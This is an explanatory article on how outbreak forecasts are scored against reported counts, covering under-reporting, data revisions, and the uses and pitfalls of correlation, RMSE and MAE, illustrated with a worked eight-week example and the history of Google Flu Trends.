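# Accuracy Measures for Comparing Infectious-Disease Outbreak Forecasts

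## What an outbreak forecast is scored against

An outbreak forecast is a quantitative prediction about the course of an infectious disease, made before the relevant data come in, such as how many people with influenza will enter hospital next week or in which month dengue will peak. Health agencies use such forecasts to plan staffing, beds and public warnings. Several teams usually forecast the same outbreak by different methods, so agencies and researchers compare their forecasts using accuracy measures, which are formulas that combine many forecasts and the counts that followed into one score. In *What to know before forecasting the flu* (2018), Chakraborty, Lewis and colleagues, whose team had won a US government forecasting tournament, counted seven metrics for about ten different quantities and found no accepted measure of performance. The choice of measure matters because the same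 set of forecasts can have a different winner under a different measure.

### The parts of a comparison

Every comparison starts with a target, the quantity that the forecasters try to predict. In *Forecasts of Flu Hospital Admissions* (2026), from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the target is the number of new laboratory-confirmed influenza admissions that hospitals report in a week. Each region, either the whole country or a single state, has its own forecasts. The horizon is how far ahead a forecast extends. On December 2, 2026, the latest count was for the week ending November 28, and the forecasts ran through the week ending December 19. For that last week, CDC expected between 14,200 and 53,300 reported admissions nationally.

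A forecast's stated horizon can differ from its actual one. Teams in the European COVID-19 Forecast Hub submitted on Mondays for weeks that ended on Saturdays, so "one to four weeks ahead" meant 5, 12, 19 and 26 days, as *Human judgement forecasting of COVID-19 in the UK* points out. The choice of target also affects the score. Rodríguez, Kamarthi and colleagues (2022) note in *Data-Centric Epidemic Forecasting* that several early COVID-19 papers forecast cumulative totals, whereas the CDC later preferred new cases per period. A cumulative total is easy to forecast with a small percentage error because most of the cases in it are already known.

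A point forecast is a single number, such as 25 cases of dengue haemorrhagic fever in Singapore in a certain week (Lauer, Brown and Reich, 2020, *Infectious Disease Forecasting for Public Health*). A probabilistic forecast attaches probabilities to the possible outcomes. For example, 25 may be the most likely count but have only a 10% chance of being exactly right. Many teams express these probabilities as prediction intervals, which are ranges that should contain the later count a stated share of the time. An outbreak warning predicts only whether the count will reach some threshold. Forecasters can give a yes or no, or a risk score that is higher when an outbreak is more likely.

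An average miss of 20 cases may be good or bad, depending on how hard the outbreak was to predict. Evaluators therefore include a persistence baseline, a reference forecast that repeats the last reported count for every later week. *Adaptive COVID-19 Trajectory Forecasting Using MAB-Inspired Ensemble Weighting* (2026) uses this simple version. *A systematic comparison of physics-informed neural networks and mechanistic models* (2026) uses a probabilistic version, which starts from the last count, adds randomly chosen weekly changes, and repeats this 10,000 times. The rises and falls balance out, so the median stays at about the last count while the range around it widens with the forecast horizon.

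Lauer and colleagues describe dividing a model's average error by that of a baseline model. A ratio of 0.9 means the model had 10% less error than the baseline, and a ratio above 1 means it had more. *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* (2024), which used the weighted interval score (WIS, a generalisation of absolute error to prediction intervals), found that only six of 23 models beat the baseline in 2021–22. *Mind the Baseline* tested ten kinds of baseline on data from COVID-19 and influenza forecast comparisons, and the share of influenza models that beat the baseline ranged from 10% to 93% depending on which one was used. Readers therefore need to know which baseline a team used before they can interpret its claim to have beaten it.

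Most large comparisons take place in forecast hubs, shared platforms that collect dated forecasts from many teams in one format and score them together. In the early 2010s, US influenza modellers mostly published their results months or years after the fact, for different targets and with different metrics, according to a CDC speaker in the workshop report *Redefining pandemic preparedness*. The CDC responded with an open challenge for the 2013–14 season, now known as FluSight. *Responding to the Return of Influenza in the United States* recounts how that experience helped a COVID-19 hub start quickly in early 2020. A European hub followed in March 2021. It asked each team for 23 quantiles per target (the values that the count should stay below with 1%, 2.5%, 5% probability and so on), checked the format automatically and combined the eligible forecasts into one, called an ensemble.

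The weekly deadline matters most because it prevents teams from adjusting a forecast after seeing the count. Hubs also save each team from having to design its own test. In the first week of December 2026, 43 groups contributed 53 forecasts to CDC's influenza ensemble. Bracher and Funk (2026), in *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts*, observe that public leader boards and a clear numerical task have made the hubs a popular place to test AI-driven modelling. *Chronos-2* (2026), for example, compares a general-purpose time-series model with the ensemble of RespiCast, the hub of the European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control, and reports competitive results at short horizons and better results at longer ones.

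### From infection to published count

A hub fixes the forecasts, the dates and the format, but it cannot supply the true incidence, which is the number of new infections or illnesses that occurred in a place and period. Nobody observes true incidence directly, so evaluators use the reported count, which is the number of cases that the surveillance system recorded. The reporting fraction is the share of true cases included in that count.

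Desta, Ota and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating the Under-ascertainment of COVID-19 cases in Toronto, Ontario*, estimated how many cases were missed at each step between infection and report in the city's first wave, from March to May 2020. Of every 18 people infected, about 15 had symptoms. Between six and seven of those met the testing criteria then in force, 2.4 sought care, 1.6 got a test, and the test detected the virus in 1.25. One was included in Toronto Public Health's count of laboratory-confirmed symptomatic cases. This reporting fraction of about one in eighteen has a plausible range from one in twelve to one in twenty-nine.

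Even that range depends on a generous assumption about how many people who sought care were tested. In the survey that supplied several of the steps, only 17 to 23% of them said they got a test. The researchers thought this was too low and used 75% as the most likely value, based on a study of the H1N1 influenza pandemic. If they had used the survey's figure, they would have estimated three to four times as many infections per reported case. The share of cases that were reported also rose over time. Before March 13 there were about 23 people with symptoms for each reported case; from April 10, under wider testing criteria, there were about 12. A forecaster who looked only at reported cases over those weeks would have seen growth that came partly from changes in testing.

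Surveillance misses seasonal influenza cases at somewhat different points. According to CDC, many people recover without seeing a doctor, and doctors do not test most of those who come, because the result usually would not change the treatment. Others come too late for a test to detect the virus, and some common tests miss true infections. States are not required to report individual flu cases to CDC. Epidemiologists divide such losses, which lower the reporting fraction, into two types, as *Disease Burden of 32 Infectious Diseases in the Netherlands, 2007-2011* does. Under-ascertainment occurs when people with symptoms never contact the health services, and under-reporting occurs when they do but the case is misdiagnosed, misclassified or not passed on.

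Each step also takes time. In *Toward World Models for Epidemiology*, Memon, Su and colleagues (2026) put the combined lag from incubation, care-seeking, testing and reporting at days to weeks, and they describe reported cases as noisy proxies for a hidden epidemic. Agencies also keep correcting the figures after publication as late reports arrive and doubtful cases change category.

Forecasts are scored only against the reported count, at whatever stage of correction. The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub told its teams in advance that it would judge forecasts of deaths against the tallies of Johns Hopkins University, and *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* calls those tallies the "ground truth". *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* uses the same phrase for reported cases from the same source. This is fair to the teams, who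 knew which data would be used and could train their models on them. But the score measures distance to the reported count, not to true incidence, so a good score shows that a team predicted the output of a surveillance system.

### Four faults in the count

Reported counts depart from true incidence in four ways, and each does something different to a score.

Random noise is the scatter that remains even when the system works identically every week. For example, one patient sees a doctor on Saturday and another on Monday, or a family of five falls ill together. If a small region can expect 10 reported cases and the scatter follows the usual Poisson model for counts, the standard deviation is √10, or about 3, so 7 or 13 cases would not be unusual. No forecaster can predict this noise, so every forecasting method has a minimum average error.

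When only a fraction of cases is reported, the whole series is too low. *Measuring underreporting and under-ascertainment in infectious disease datasets* finds some underestimation in most surveillance systems. If the reporting fraction stays constant, the curve keeps its shape and its peak stays in the right week. If the fraction drifts, the curve changes shape for reasons unrelated to the disease. Chakraborty and colleagues show that fewer US clinics report flu-like illness towards the end of the season, which partly explains why the count falls then. In the first week of December 2026, CDC listed 35 states and other jurisdictions, including California, Texas and New York, where fewer than 80% of hospitals had sent complete data for the latest week. The national figure was also below 80%. CDC warned that low reporting could affect the forecasts.

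A data revision is a later change to a published count. One week can therefore have several counts, and evaluators have to track the data version, meaning the data as they stood on a given date. Chakraborty and colleagues found that US figures for flu-like illness settled in about two weeks and those for Chile, Costa Rica and Peru within five, while those for Argentina, Colombia and Mexico could take more than ten. A forecast made from an early version may score poorly against the final one. Testing a model on corrected data that nobody had at the time overstates its accuracy.

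Reporting anomalies are counts distorted by the reporting process, such as a backlog of old cases released in a single week. Lauer and colleagues mention dips over holidays and jumps at the end of the season, when officials prepare their final reports. US COVID-19 death counts include many odder cases. *Interval forecasts of weekly incident and cumulative COVID-19 mortality* records sudden jumps in Oklahoma in April 2021 and in Delaware that July, and a sharp drop in West Virginia that suggests a new definition of a COVID-19 death. Johns Hopkins moved large backlogs to their proper dates where it knew them, but some anomalies stayed in the final data. Such corrections could leave a week with zero or negative deaths, and *A retrospective assessment of COVID-19 model performance in the USA* excludes those weeks from its analysis.

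Noise tends to average out over many weeks, but a low reporting fraction persists however long the series is, and an anomaly can remain in the record permanently.

### Eight weeks, four forecasts

The common measures are easiest to follow on a small invented outbreak. A region reports 10, 20, 40, 80, 100, 60, 30 and 20 cases over eight weeks, after reporting 5 the week before. Four forecasters each give one number per week. Half always forecasts half the reported count, and Shifted always forecasts 15 cases too many. Capped forecasts the exact count when it is 50 or lower, and 50 otherwise. Lag is the persistence baseline at a horizon of one week, so it repeats the previous week's count.

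| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported count | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 | 100 | 60 | 30 | 20 |
| Half | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 50 | 30 | 15 | 10 |
| Shifted | 25 | 35 | 55 | 95 | 115 | 75 | 45 | 35 |
| Capped | 10 | 20 | 40 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| Lag | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 | 100 | 60 | 30 |

For a given week, f is the forecast and y is the reported count. The number of weeks is n, and Σ means a sum over all weeks.

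- Correlation is the degree to which forecasts and counts rise and fall together in a straight-line relation, from −1 to 1. With a = f − mean(f) and b = y − mean(y), it equals Σab / √(Σa² × Σb²).
- Mean absolute error (MAE) is the average size of the misses: Σ|f − y| / n.
- Root-mean-square error (RMSE) is the square root of the average squared miss: √(Σ(f − y)² / n).
- Area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) is the chance that a random outbreak week gets a higher risk score than a random non-outbreak week. It equals the number of outbreak/non-outbreak pairs in the right order, plus half the ties, divided by the number of all pairs.

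MAE and RMSE are measured in cases, and lower is better. *Forecasting Based on Surveillance Data* (Held and Meyer, 2018) sets out the scheme for point forecasts that both measures build on, in which the evaluator gives each forecast a penalty and averages the penalties. The Capped forecast misses in only three of the eight weeks, by 30, 50 and 10 cases, so its MAE is 90/8 = 11.25 and its RMSE is √(3,500/8) = 20.9.

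For AUC, an outbreak week is one with at least 60 reported cases, and each forecast serves as the risk score. Weeks 4, 5 and 6 qualify and the other five do not, which gives 3 × 5 = 15 pairs of one outbreak week and one non-outbreak week. Lag orders 14 of them correctly. The exception is the pair of weeks 4 and 7, because Lag forecast 40 cases for week 4, an outbreak week, and 60 for week 7, which was not.

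| Forecast | Correlation | MAE | RMSE | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 1.00 | 22.5 | 27.0 | 1.00 |
| Shifted | 1.00 | 15 | 15 | 1.00 |
| Capped | 0.91 | 11.25 | 20.9 | 1.00 |
| Lag | 0.67 | 21.9 | 25.3 | 0.93 |

The best forecast depends on the measure. Capped has the lowest MAE, even though it missed the height of the outbreak by half. Shifted has the lowest RMSE. Half and Shifted tie for the highest correlation, and Half, Shifted and Capped all have the same AUC. Half has a perfect correlation and AUC, but its MAE is 1.03 times that of Lag, so a health department that cared about the size of the errors would have done slightly better by using last week's number as its forecast.

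All of these scores compare forecasts with the reported count rather than with true incidence. If the reporting fraction in this region were one half, true incidence would have been 20, 40, 80, 160, 200, 120, 60, 40. A fifth forecaster who predicted exactly those numbers would score 1.00 on both correlation and AUC, but would have an MAE of 45 and an RMSE of 54.1, the worst of the five on both.

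## What correlation measures and what it hides

A forecaster can get every number wrong and still have a perfect correlation with the reported counts, as Half did in the running example. The usual correlation coefficient, Pearson's, depends only on how forecasts and counts move around their own averages. Researchers have still often used correlation as their main evidence that a disease-tracking system works. The best-known of these systems, Google Flu Trends, overestimated one US influenza season by a factor of more than two while its correlation stayed near 0.95.

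### From deviations to a coefficient

The calculation first replaces each value with its distance from the mean of its series. The reported counts have a mean of 45 and Half's forecasts a mean of 22.5, so in week 5 the count of 100 becomes +55 and the forecast of 50 becomes +27.5. The calculation then multiplies the two distances for each week. The product is positive when the forecast and count are on the same side of their means, and negative when they are on opposite sides. Half's eight products add up to 3,600. This sum would be larger in a larger outbreak, so the last step divides it by the highest value it could reach given the spread of the two series. That maximum is √(1,800 × 7,200) = 3,600, where 1,800 is the sum of squared distances for the forecasts and 7,200 is the sum for the counts, so the correlation is 1.

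Adding 15 cases to every forecast also raises their mean by 15, so each forecast's distance from the mean stays the same. Halving every forecast halves these distances, which halves both the numerator and the denominator of the correlation. Adding a constant or multiplying by a positive constant therefore doesn't change the correlation. Steady under-reporting multiplies case counts by a constant fraction, so it can't lower the correlation. For the same reason, correlation can't be used to detect forecasts that are consistently half or double the count.

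Pearson correlation also assumes a straight-line relation. Spearman's rank correlation drops this assumption by replacing each value with its rank and then doing the same calculation, so any forecast that puts the weeks in the right order gets 1. Capped's score rises from 0.91 to 0.98, because its only ordering error is a three-way tie at the top, and Lag's rises from 0.67 to 0.77. Ranks also limit the effect of extreme values. Teaching slides from ICTP, a physics institute in Trieste, use the series 2, 9, 189, 3, 21 and 7, in which 189 would dominate a Pearson correlation but ranks only one place above 21.

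### Splitting the squared error

The mean squared error (MSE), the square of RMSE, is the sum of three terms, and correlation affects only one of them. Let s_f and s_y be the standard deviations of the forecasts and counts (dividing by n), r the correlation between forecasts and counts, and bias the mean forecast minus the mean count.

1. The average of the squared misses equals the square of the average miss plus the variance of the misses: MSE = bias² + var(f − y).
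2. The variance of a difference is var(f − y) = s_f² + s_y² − 2 r s_f s_y.
3. Since s_f² + s_y² = (s_f − s_y)² + 2 s_f s_y, it follows that MSE = bias² + (s_f − s_y)² + 2 s_f s_y (1 − r).

The first part measures the error in the overall level, the second the error in the size of the swings, and the third the error in their pattern. In the running example, s_y is 30.

| Forecast | Bias² | (s_f − s_y)² | 2 s_f s_y (1 − r) | MSE | 1 − MSE / s_y² |
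|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 506.25 | 225 | 0 | 731.25 | 0.19 |
| Shifted | 225 | 0 | 0 | 225 | 0.75 |
| Capped | 126.56 | 226.57 | 84.37 | 437.50 | 0.51 |
| Lag | 3.52 | 3.65 | 633.45 | 640.62 | 0.29 |

Half and Lag have similar total errors for different reasons. Half's level and swings are both wrong, and doubling its forecasts would remove all of its error. Lag's level and swings are about right, but its forecasts are a week late, so 99% of its error is in the last term. Multiplying its forecasts by one constant and adding another would, at best, reduce its MSE from 641 to 497.

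The last column of the table is a skill score, which compares a forecast's MSE with that of a reference forecast that gives the average count every week. A perfect forecast scores 1. In 1988, Allan Murphy showed that this score equals r² − (r − s_f/s_y)² − (bias/s_y)², and climpred, a software package for checking climate predictions, includes his version. For Half, the formula gives 1 − 0.25 − 0.5625, or about 0.19. Both subtracted terms are squares, so the skill cannot exceed r². Murphy and Epstein (1989), in *Skill scores and correlation coefficients in model verification*, therefore interpreted a squared correlation as potential skill, the skill a forecast could achieve if its level and swings were corrected. Half's potential skill is 1, compared with an actual skill of 0.19.

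The same score is better known in epidemiology as the coefficient of determination, or R², computed against the observations. Many papers also use "R²" for the squared correlation, which can be very different. Unlike the squared correlation, the coefficient of determination can be negative, and it is whenever a forecast has a larger squared error than the average of the observations. For the forecaster who predicted true incidence at twice the reported counts, it is −2.25, although the squared correlation is 1. In *A hybrid STL–LightGBM framework with probabilistic forecasting for Influenza A incidence*, Alahmadi, Awadalla and colleagues (2026) forecast monthly influenza A cases in Saudi Arabia, where the virus almost vanished in 2020–2021 and then rebounded to a record in October 2023. A forecast that repeated the same month of the previous year had an R² of −0.327 over the full study period,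 so its squared error was about a third larger than that of the average.

Murphy (1995), in *The coefficients of correlation and determination as measures of performance*, concluded that these coefficients alone could not firmly establish how good a forecast was or which of two was better. Weather forecasters now usually treat the components separately. *WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research*, a guide from the World Meteorological Organization, lists association, bias and accuracy as separate attributes of a forecast, and correlation measures only the first. A standard for long-range forecasts on the Met Office website specifies the correlation, variance and bias terms alongside the total. Hodson, Over and Foks (2021), in *Mean squared error, deconstructed*, applied several such splits to three river-flow models at 1,021 US gauges and recommended them for comparing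 models generally.

### Slow series and shared seasons

Disease counts usually change gradually, so last week's count is a good guide to this week's. *Influenza forecast optimization when using different surveillance data types and geographic scale* (Morita, Kramer and colleagues, 2018) measured how strongly six influenza series from Arizona and Indiana correlated with themselves one week earlier. Five had correlations above 0.85, and the sixth, a noisy series of deaths, had a correlation of 0.56. A one-week persistence baseline has roughly the same correlation by construction, so a forecaster who reports 0.85 for next week may have added nothing beyond that baseline. Lag's correlation was only 0.67 in the running example because that outbreak rises and collapses within eight weeks.

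Simple statistical baselines do even better. In *Combining Search, Social Media, and Traditional Data Sources to Improve Influenza Surveillance*, Santillana, Nguyen and colleagues (2015) estimated the share of US doctor visits that were for flu-like illness before CDC published the figure. A baseline that used only the three previous weeks of CDC data had a correlation of 0.930. Their best model, which combined five other sources, had 0.989. The correlation rose by only 0.059, while the RMSE fell from 0.50 to 0.18 percentage points, a reduction of almost two thirds. Rankings by correlation are also fragile when the values are this close to 1. Google Flu Trends had a correlation of 0.980 and a model built on Google Trends, a public service for search volumes, had 0.978, but the Google Trends model had a 26% lower RMSE.

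When a series changes slowly, forecasts can correlate highly with it, but this advantage shrinks as they reach further ahead. *Predicting seasonal influenza using supermarket retail records* (Miliou, Xiong and colleagues, 2021) includes a baseline for Italy built only on past influenza reports. Its correlation was 0.95 one week beyond the latest report and 0.77 at four weeks, while the average percentage error rose from 10% to 28%. With the best supermarket data, the four-week correlation was 0.91, which is better evidence of a useful model than any one-week figure in the study.

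A shared season can produce a high correlation between unrelated things. In the paper behind Google Flu Trends, *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data*, Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues (2009) looked for the searches that best matched CDC's figures. The top 100 included searches about high school basketball, which Americans play in the influenza season, and number 81 was "oscar nominations". Evaluators can remove the shared season by subtracting the usual value for the time of year from both forecasts and counts. Meteorologists call the correlation of what remains the anomaly correlation, and Murphy and Epstein studied this version. A forecast scores well on it only by predicting how a season departs from the average one.

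### Pooling regions of different size

Differences in population can raise a correlation even more than a season can. Suppose a small region reports 8, 10 and 12 cases in three weeks and a large one reports 800, 1,000 and 1,200. A forecaster predicts 12, 10 and 8 for the first and 1,200, 1,000 and 800 for the second. Both forecasts fall while the counts rise, so the correlation is −1 in each region, but pooling all six pairs gives a correlation of 0.90. Nearly all the variation is between the two regions, so the forecaster only needed to know which region was larger to get a high correlation.

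The pooled value approaches 1 as the differences between regions grow relative to the weekly changes within them. This makes it nearly useless for comparing models across, say, all US states, because population alone is enough to predict that California will have more cases than Wyoming. Calculating one correlation per region and reporting the whole set or its average avoids this problem. Ginsberg and colleagues did this for nine US regions. Before averaging the correlations they used to rank searches, they applied Fisher's z-transformation, ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), which stretches the scale near 1 so that a step from 0.95 to 0.99 counts for more than one from 0.50 to 0.54.

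### Noise and a single bad week

Random noise in the reports lowers a correlation even when the forecast is no worse. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman, who also devised the rank correlation, gave a formula for the size of this effect, which statisticians call attenuation:

observed r = true r × √(signal share of forecasts × signal share of reports)

The signal share is the fraction of a series' variance that is not noise. If the forecast has no noise, only noise in the reports lowers the measured correlation. A true correlation of 0.90 is then measured as 0.85 if the reports' signal share is 90% (0.90 × √0.9), and as 0.64 if it is 50% (0.90 × √0.5).

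Correlation penalises forecasts for small regions. Suppose the eight counts in the running example were the expected numbers of reported cases, with Poisson noise on top. The signal would have a variance of 900 and the noise an average variance of 45, so a forecaster who knew the expected numbers exactly could expect a correlation of about 0.98. In a region a tenth the size, the signal variance would fall a hundredfold to 9 but the noise variance only tenfold to 4.5, so the same knowledge would give a correlation of about 0.82. An evaluator who compared the two correlations directly would wrongly conclude that the forecaster understood the smaller region less well.

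Noise in the data used to make a forecast also lowers its correlation. Volkova, Ayton and colleagues (2017), in *Forecasting influenza-like illness dynamics for military populations*, predicted flu-like illness near 31 military sites, partly from Twitter messages, and found higher correlations and smaller errors where more messages were available. Attenuation is a plausible reason, though the sites' influenza seasons also differed. Correlation lost to noisy input data reflects a real weakness of the forecast, so a correction meant to be fair to forecasters should cover only the noise in the reports.

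The formula assumes that the noise is unrelated to the true course of the outbreak, to the forecast, and to any noise in the forecast. News coverage can violate the last assumption. Ginsberg and colleagues warned that a panic could make healthy people search for influenza, and in the first weeks of the 2009 pandemic people with mild illness also went to the doctor more readily. Errors in a search-based estimate and in the official figures would then rise together, raising the correlation instead of lowering it. Trusting a corrected value therefore requires good evidence about where the noise comes from.

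A single reporting anomaly can lower correlation more than weeks of ordinary noise. If the region in the running example releases a backlog of 100 old cases in week 7, that week's count rises from 30 to 130, and Half's correlation falls from 1.00 to 0.59 even though the forecast hasn't changed. Spearman's rank correlation falls less, to 0.76, because week 7 moves up only four places in the ranking however large the backlog is.

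### The case of Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends, launched in November 2008, estimated the weekly share of US doctor visits that were for flu-like illness. Its estimates came about a day after each week ended, one to two weeks before CDC published its own figure. To build it, Ginsberg and colleagues tested 50 million common searches one at a time, ranked them by their average correlation with CDC's regional figures, and kept the 45 that worked best together. The model's mean correlation with CDC's figures across nine regions was 0.90 for the weeks used to fit it. For 42 later, held-out weeks, the mean was 0.97, with no region below 0.92. *Social media*, a later review of outbreak surveillance, says the system was initially "97% accurate", which is probably a misreading of this correlation. A correlation of 0.97 does not mean that 97% of the estimates were right, or that they were within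 3% of CDC's figures.

The first serious test came in spring 2009 with a new H1N1 influenza virus. Cook, Conrad and colleagues (2011), a team from Google and CDC, found in *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* that the original model's correlation with CDC's figures was 0.912 from March to December 2009, marginally higher than the 0.906 of the preceding five and a half years. But the RMSE tripled between the two periods, from 0.6 to 1.8 percentage points of all visits. The later estimates were too low by 1.4 points on average. This bias accounts for about 60% of the squared error, and correlation does not measure it.

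The figure of 0.912 also hid a failure in the pandemic's first months. From March to early August, the correlation was only 0.29. The autumn wave, with a correlation of 0.916, dominated the overall figure because it was much larger, just as a large region dominates a pooled calculation.

*Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* (Olson, Konty and colleagues, 2013) reported a very different correlation for the same model in the same wave. Its national R², here a squared correlation, was 0.91, or a correlation of about 0.95. Cook and colleagues started on March 29 and left out two weeks of intense media attention, whereas Olson and colleagues counted from April 26 to August 1. With only about 15 weekly values, the choice of weeks can change a correlation greatly.

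The evidence on the size of the first wave is clearer. Olson and colleagues added up flu-like visits above the seasonal baseline and found that the original model had captured 3% of the national excess. In New York City, the squared correlation was 0.78, but the model's estimate for the peak week was 1.4% of visits, while the city's emergency departments recorded 14.3%. The estimate rose by 0.05 percentage points for each percentage-point rise in the recorded share. The comparison is somewhat harsh, because the model's estimates covered the whole state and its designers had fitted it to data from a different kind of clinic. Dividing every estimate by 20 would not change the correlation, however, so correlation can't detect this kind of error.

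Google replaced the model in September 2009, and the new version followed the autumn wave closely at the national level. It later overestimated flu, whereas the original had underestimated it. In the 2012/13 season, its squared correlation with CDC's national figures was 0.90, but it put the peak at 10.6% of visits when the reported peak was 6.1%, and the season's excess at 2.7 times the reported amount. Each additional percentage point in the reports came with about 1.9 additional points in the estimates. If that slope and the squared correlation describe the same weeks, Murphy's formula gives a skill of about −0.23 even before subtracting anything for bias. A health department that knew the season's average would then have had a smaller squared error by assuming that average every week.

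The estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from late August 2011 to the start of September 2013, a period that includes that winter. Google stopped publishing them in 2015.

Cook and colleagues had concluded that both versions performed well before and during the pandemic, although they published the RMSE beside the correlation and noted that correlation mainly measures alignment in time. Olson and colleagues rejected that conclusion. They had often found correlations above 0.90 in periods when the system's estimates were far too high or far too low, and they recommended also measuring the errors in each epidemic's start, peak week and cumulative size. Their criticism is convincing for a system meant to gauge an epidemic's severity.

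### Questions that correlation can answer

Correlation is more useful when the question is about timing. Morita and colleagues ran one influenza model with several values of a scaling factor that converts recorded cases into infections per person. For laboratory-confirmed cases in Maricopa County, Arizona, a value of 250 gave both the highest correlation and the most accurate predictions of the peak week, whereas RMSE was lowest at 500 or 750. A hospital that needs to know when to cancel staff leave could reasonably prefer 250.

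Shifting one series against the other can also reveal a lead or a delay. For New York City in autumn 2009, Olson and colleagues found a squared correlation of 0.51 between the updated Google model and the city's data. Shifting one series by three weeks raised it to 0.89, because the estimates had climbed and peaked three weeks too early. A single correlation without a shift is weaker evidence of timing. In the 2012/13 season, the national estimates peaked three weeks late even though their squared correlation was 0.90, so reports should give the error in the peak week alongside the correlation.

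An average error has no meaning when a signal and the count have no unit in common. Santillana and colleagues compared the share of laboratory tests positive for influenza with the share of doctor visits for flu-like illness. They could report a correlation of 0.923 and that the two moved in the same direction in 69% of weeks, but they could not report an RMSE. Ortiz, Zhou and colleagues (2011), in *Monitoring Influenza Activity in the United States*, likewise used Pearson correlations to compare Google Flu Trends, doctor visits and virus tests over five seasons, and checked how much outlying weeks affected the results.

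Correlation also suits a raw signal that someone will rescale before using it, because rescaling easily corrects a wrong level or swing. Ginsberg and colleagues ranked searches by correlation for this reason, since they fitted a new multiplier and constant to each one. The correction works only while the relation between signal and count stays the same. In the 2012/13 season, the slope between Google's estimates and the reported figures was far steeper than in earlier seasons, so a correction based on the earlier seasons would have left much of the overestimate in place.

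## Root-mean-square error and mean absolute error

Mean absolute error (MAE) and root-mean-square error (RMSE) are both measured in cases. Correlation has no unit, so a hospital can't use it to judge how many patients a forecast might be off by. A miss of 50 cases counts five times as much as a miss of 10 in MAE, but 25 times as much in RMSE, because RMSE squares each miss. The choice between them can change which forecast ranks first, and it affects which number a forecaster should submit and how far one bad week of data can move the result.

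### Even and uneven misses

In the running example, Capped has a lower MAE than Shifted but a higher RMSE, because Shifted's errors are all the same size and Capped's fall in the three weeks around the peak. The peak week alone accounts for 50 of Capped's 90 cases of absolute error (56%), but 2,500 of its 3,500 units of squared error (71%). A health department that mainly needs accurate forecasts for ordinary weeks would choose Capped, and one that has to find beds at the peak would choose Shifted.

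*Mean absolute error and root mean square error*, an analysis of accuracy measures for ocean forecasts, gives the exact relation between the two:

RMSE² = MAE² + variance of the absolute misses

Shifted's errors are all the same size, so their variance is zero and the two measures agree. For Capped, the squared RMSE (437.5) is the sum of the squared MAE (126.6) and the variance of the absolute errors (310.9). Because variance can't be negative, RMSE is never lower than MAE, and a large gap between them suggests that a few bad weeks dominate. The possible gap grows with the length of the test. If a forecast is perfect except in one week out of n, its RMSE is √n times its MAE, which is 2.8 times over eight weeks and 7.2 times over a year.

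MAE and RMSE ranked two forecasts in opposite orders in a study of influenza A in Saudi Arabia by Alahmadi and colleagues. From January to June 2025, a forecast that repeated the same month of the previous year had an MAE of 137 cases and an RMSE of 240, while a standard statistical model with seasonal terms and weather data had an MAE of 194 and an RMSE of 219. Repeating last year must have missed at least one month by 418 cases or more, because the sum of the squared misses cannot exceed the largest miss multiplied by the sum of all the misses. RMSE gives large misses more weight, so with only six months in the test, one bad month could have decided the order. The team's own hybrid model had the lowest error by both measures.

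Both measures heavily penalize a forecast that predicts an outbreak's size correctly but places it too late. Suppose a forecaster predicts the outbreak in the running example at its full height but two weeks late, giving 5, 5, 10, 20, 40, 80, 100 and 60. The MAE is 37.5 and the RMSE is 43.7. A flat forecast of 45 cases every week, which predicts no outbreak at all, has an MAE of 26.25 and an RMSE of 30. The late forecast scores worse because it is too low during the real peak and too high two weeks later. An evaluator who saw only these scores would choose the flat forecast, even though the late one is more informative.

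### Forecasting the mean or the median

The flat forecast of 45 has the lowest RMSE of any constant forecast for those eight weeks, because 45 is the mean of the counts. The constant forecast with the lowest MAE is their median, 35, which has an MAE of 25. The same rule applies to a single count that is still uncertain. Let Y be the later count, μ its mean, x the forecast and E the expected value.

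1. For squared error, E(Y − x)² = var(Y) + (μ − x)². The forecaster cannot change the first term, and the second is zero only when x equals the mean.
2. For absolute error, suppose the forecaster raises x by a small amount d. The miss shrinks by d if the count turns out higher than x, and grows by d otherwise. Raising x therefore lowers the expected miss as long as the count is more likely than not to be higher than x. The gain stops at the median, where the chances on the two sides balance.

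The mean and the median are equal when the possible counts are distributed symmetrically, but outbreak counts seldom are. The Saudi series has a mean of 121 cases a month and a median of 51.5, because it includes twelve months with no cases and one with 1,570.

Suppose a region will have 0 cases with probability 0.6 and 50 cases with probability 0.4. The median is 0 and the mean is 0.4 × 50 = 20. A forecast of 0 misses by 50 cases with probability 0.4, so its expected absolute error is 20 and its RMSE is √(0.4 × 2,500) = 31.6. A forecast of 20 misses by 20 cases with probability 0.6 and by 30 with probability 0.4, so its expected absolute error is 24 and its RMSE is √(0.6 × 400 + 0.4 × 900) = 24.5.

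| Forecast | Expected absolute error | RMSE |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 31.6 |
| 20 | 24 | 24.5 |
| 50 | 30 | 38.7 |

Suppose a region has a 40% chance of an outbreak of 50 cases and a 60% chance of no cases. A forecast of 0, the median, has the lowest expected absolute error, and the same is true for any outbreak risk below 50%. MAE can therefore reward a model that never predicts an outbreak in places where outbreaks are possible but less likely than not. That model would badly serve an agency buying medicine for ten such regions, because its forecasts add up to 0 cases while the expected total is 200. Forecasting the mean of 20 cases minimizes expected squared error and gives the correct expected total, because means can be added across regions and weeks, which is generally not true of medians. However, exactly 20 cases cannot occur in this example, and no single number can express a 40%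 risk of 50 cases.

Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, showed that a mismatch between forecast and score can be badly misleading. He simulated 100,000 daily values of a volatile asset with a long-run average of 1. A "statistician" who knew how the values were generated forecast their true mean each day, an "optimist" always forecast 5, and a "pessimist" always forecast 0.05. The statistician had the lowest mean squared error, at 5.07 against 7.61 for the pessimist and 22.73 for the optimist. But the pessimist, who used no information, had the lowest mean absolute error, at 0.96 against the statistician's 0.97.

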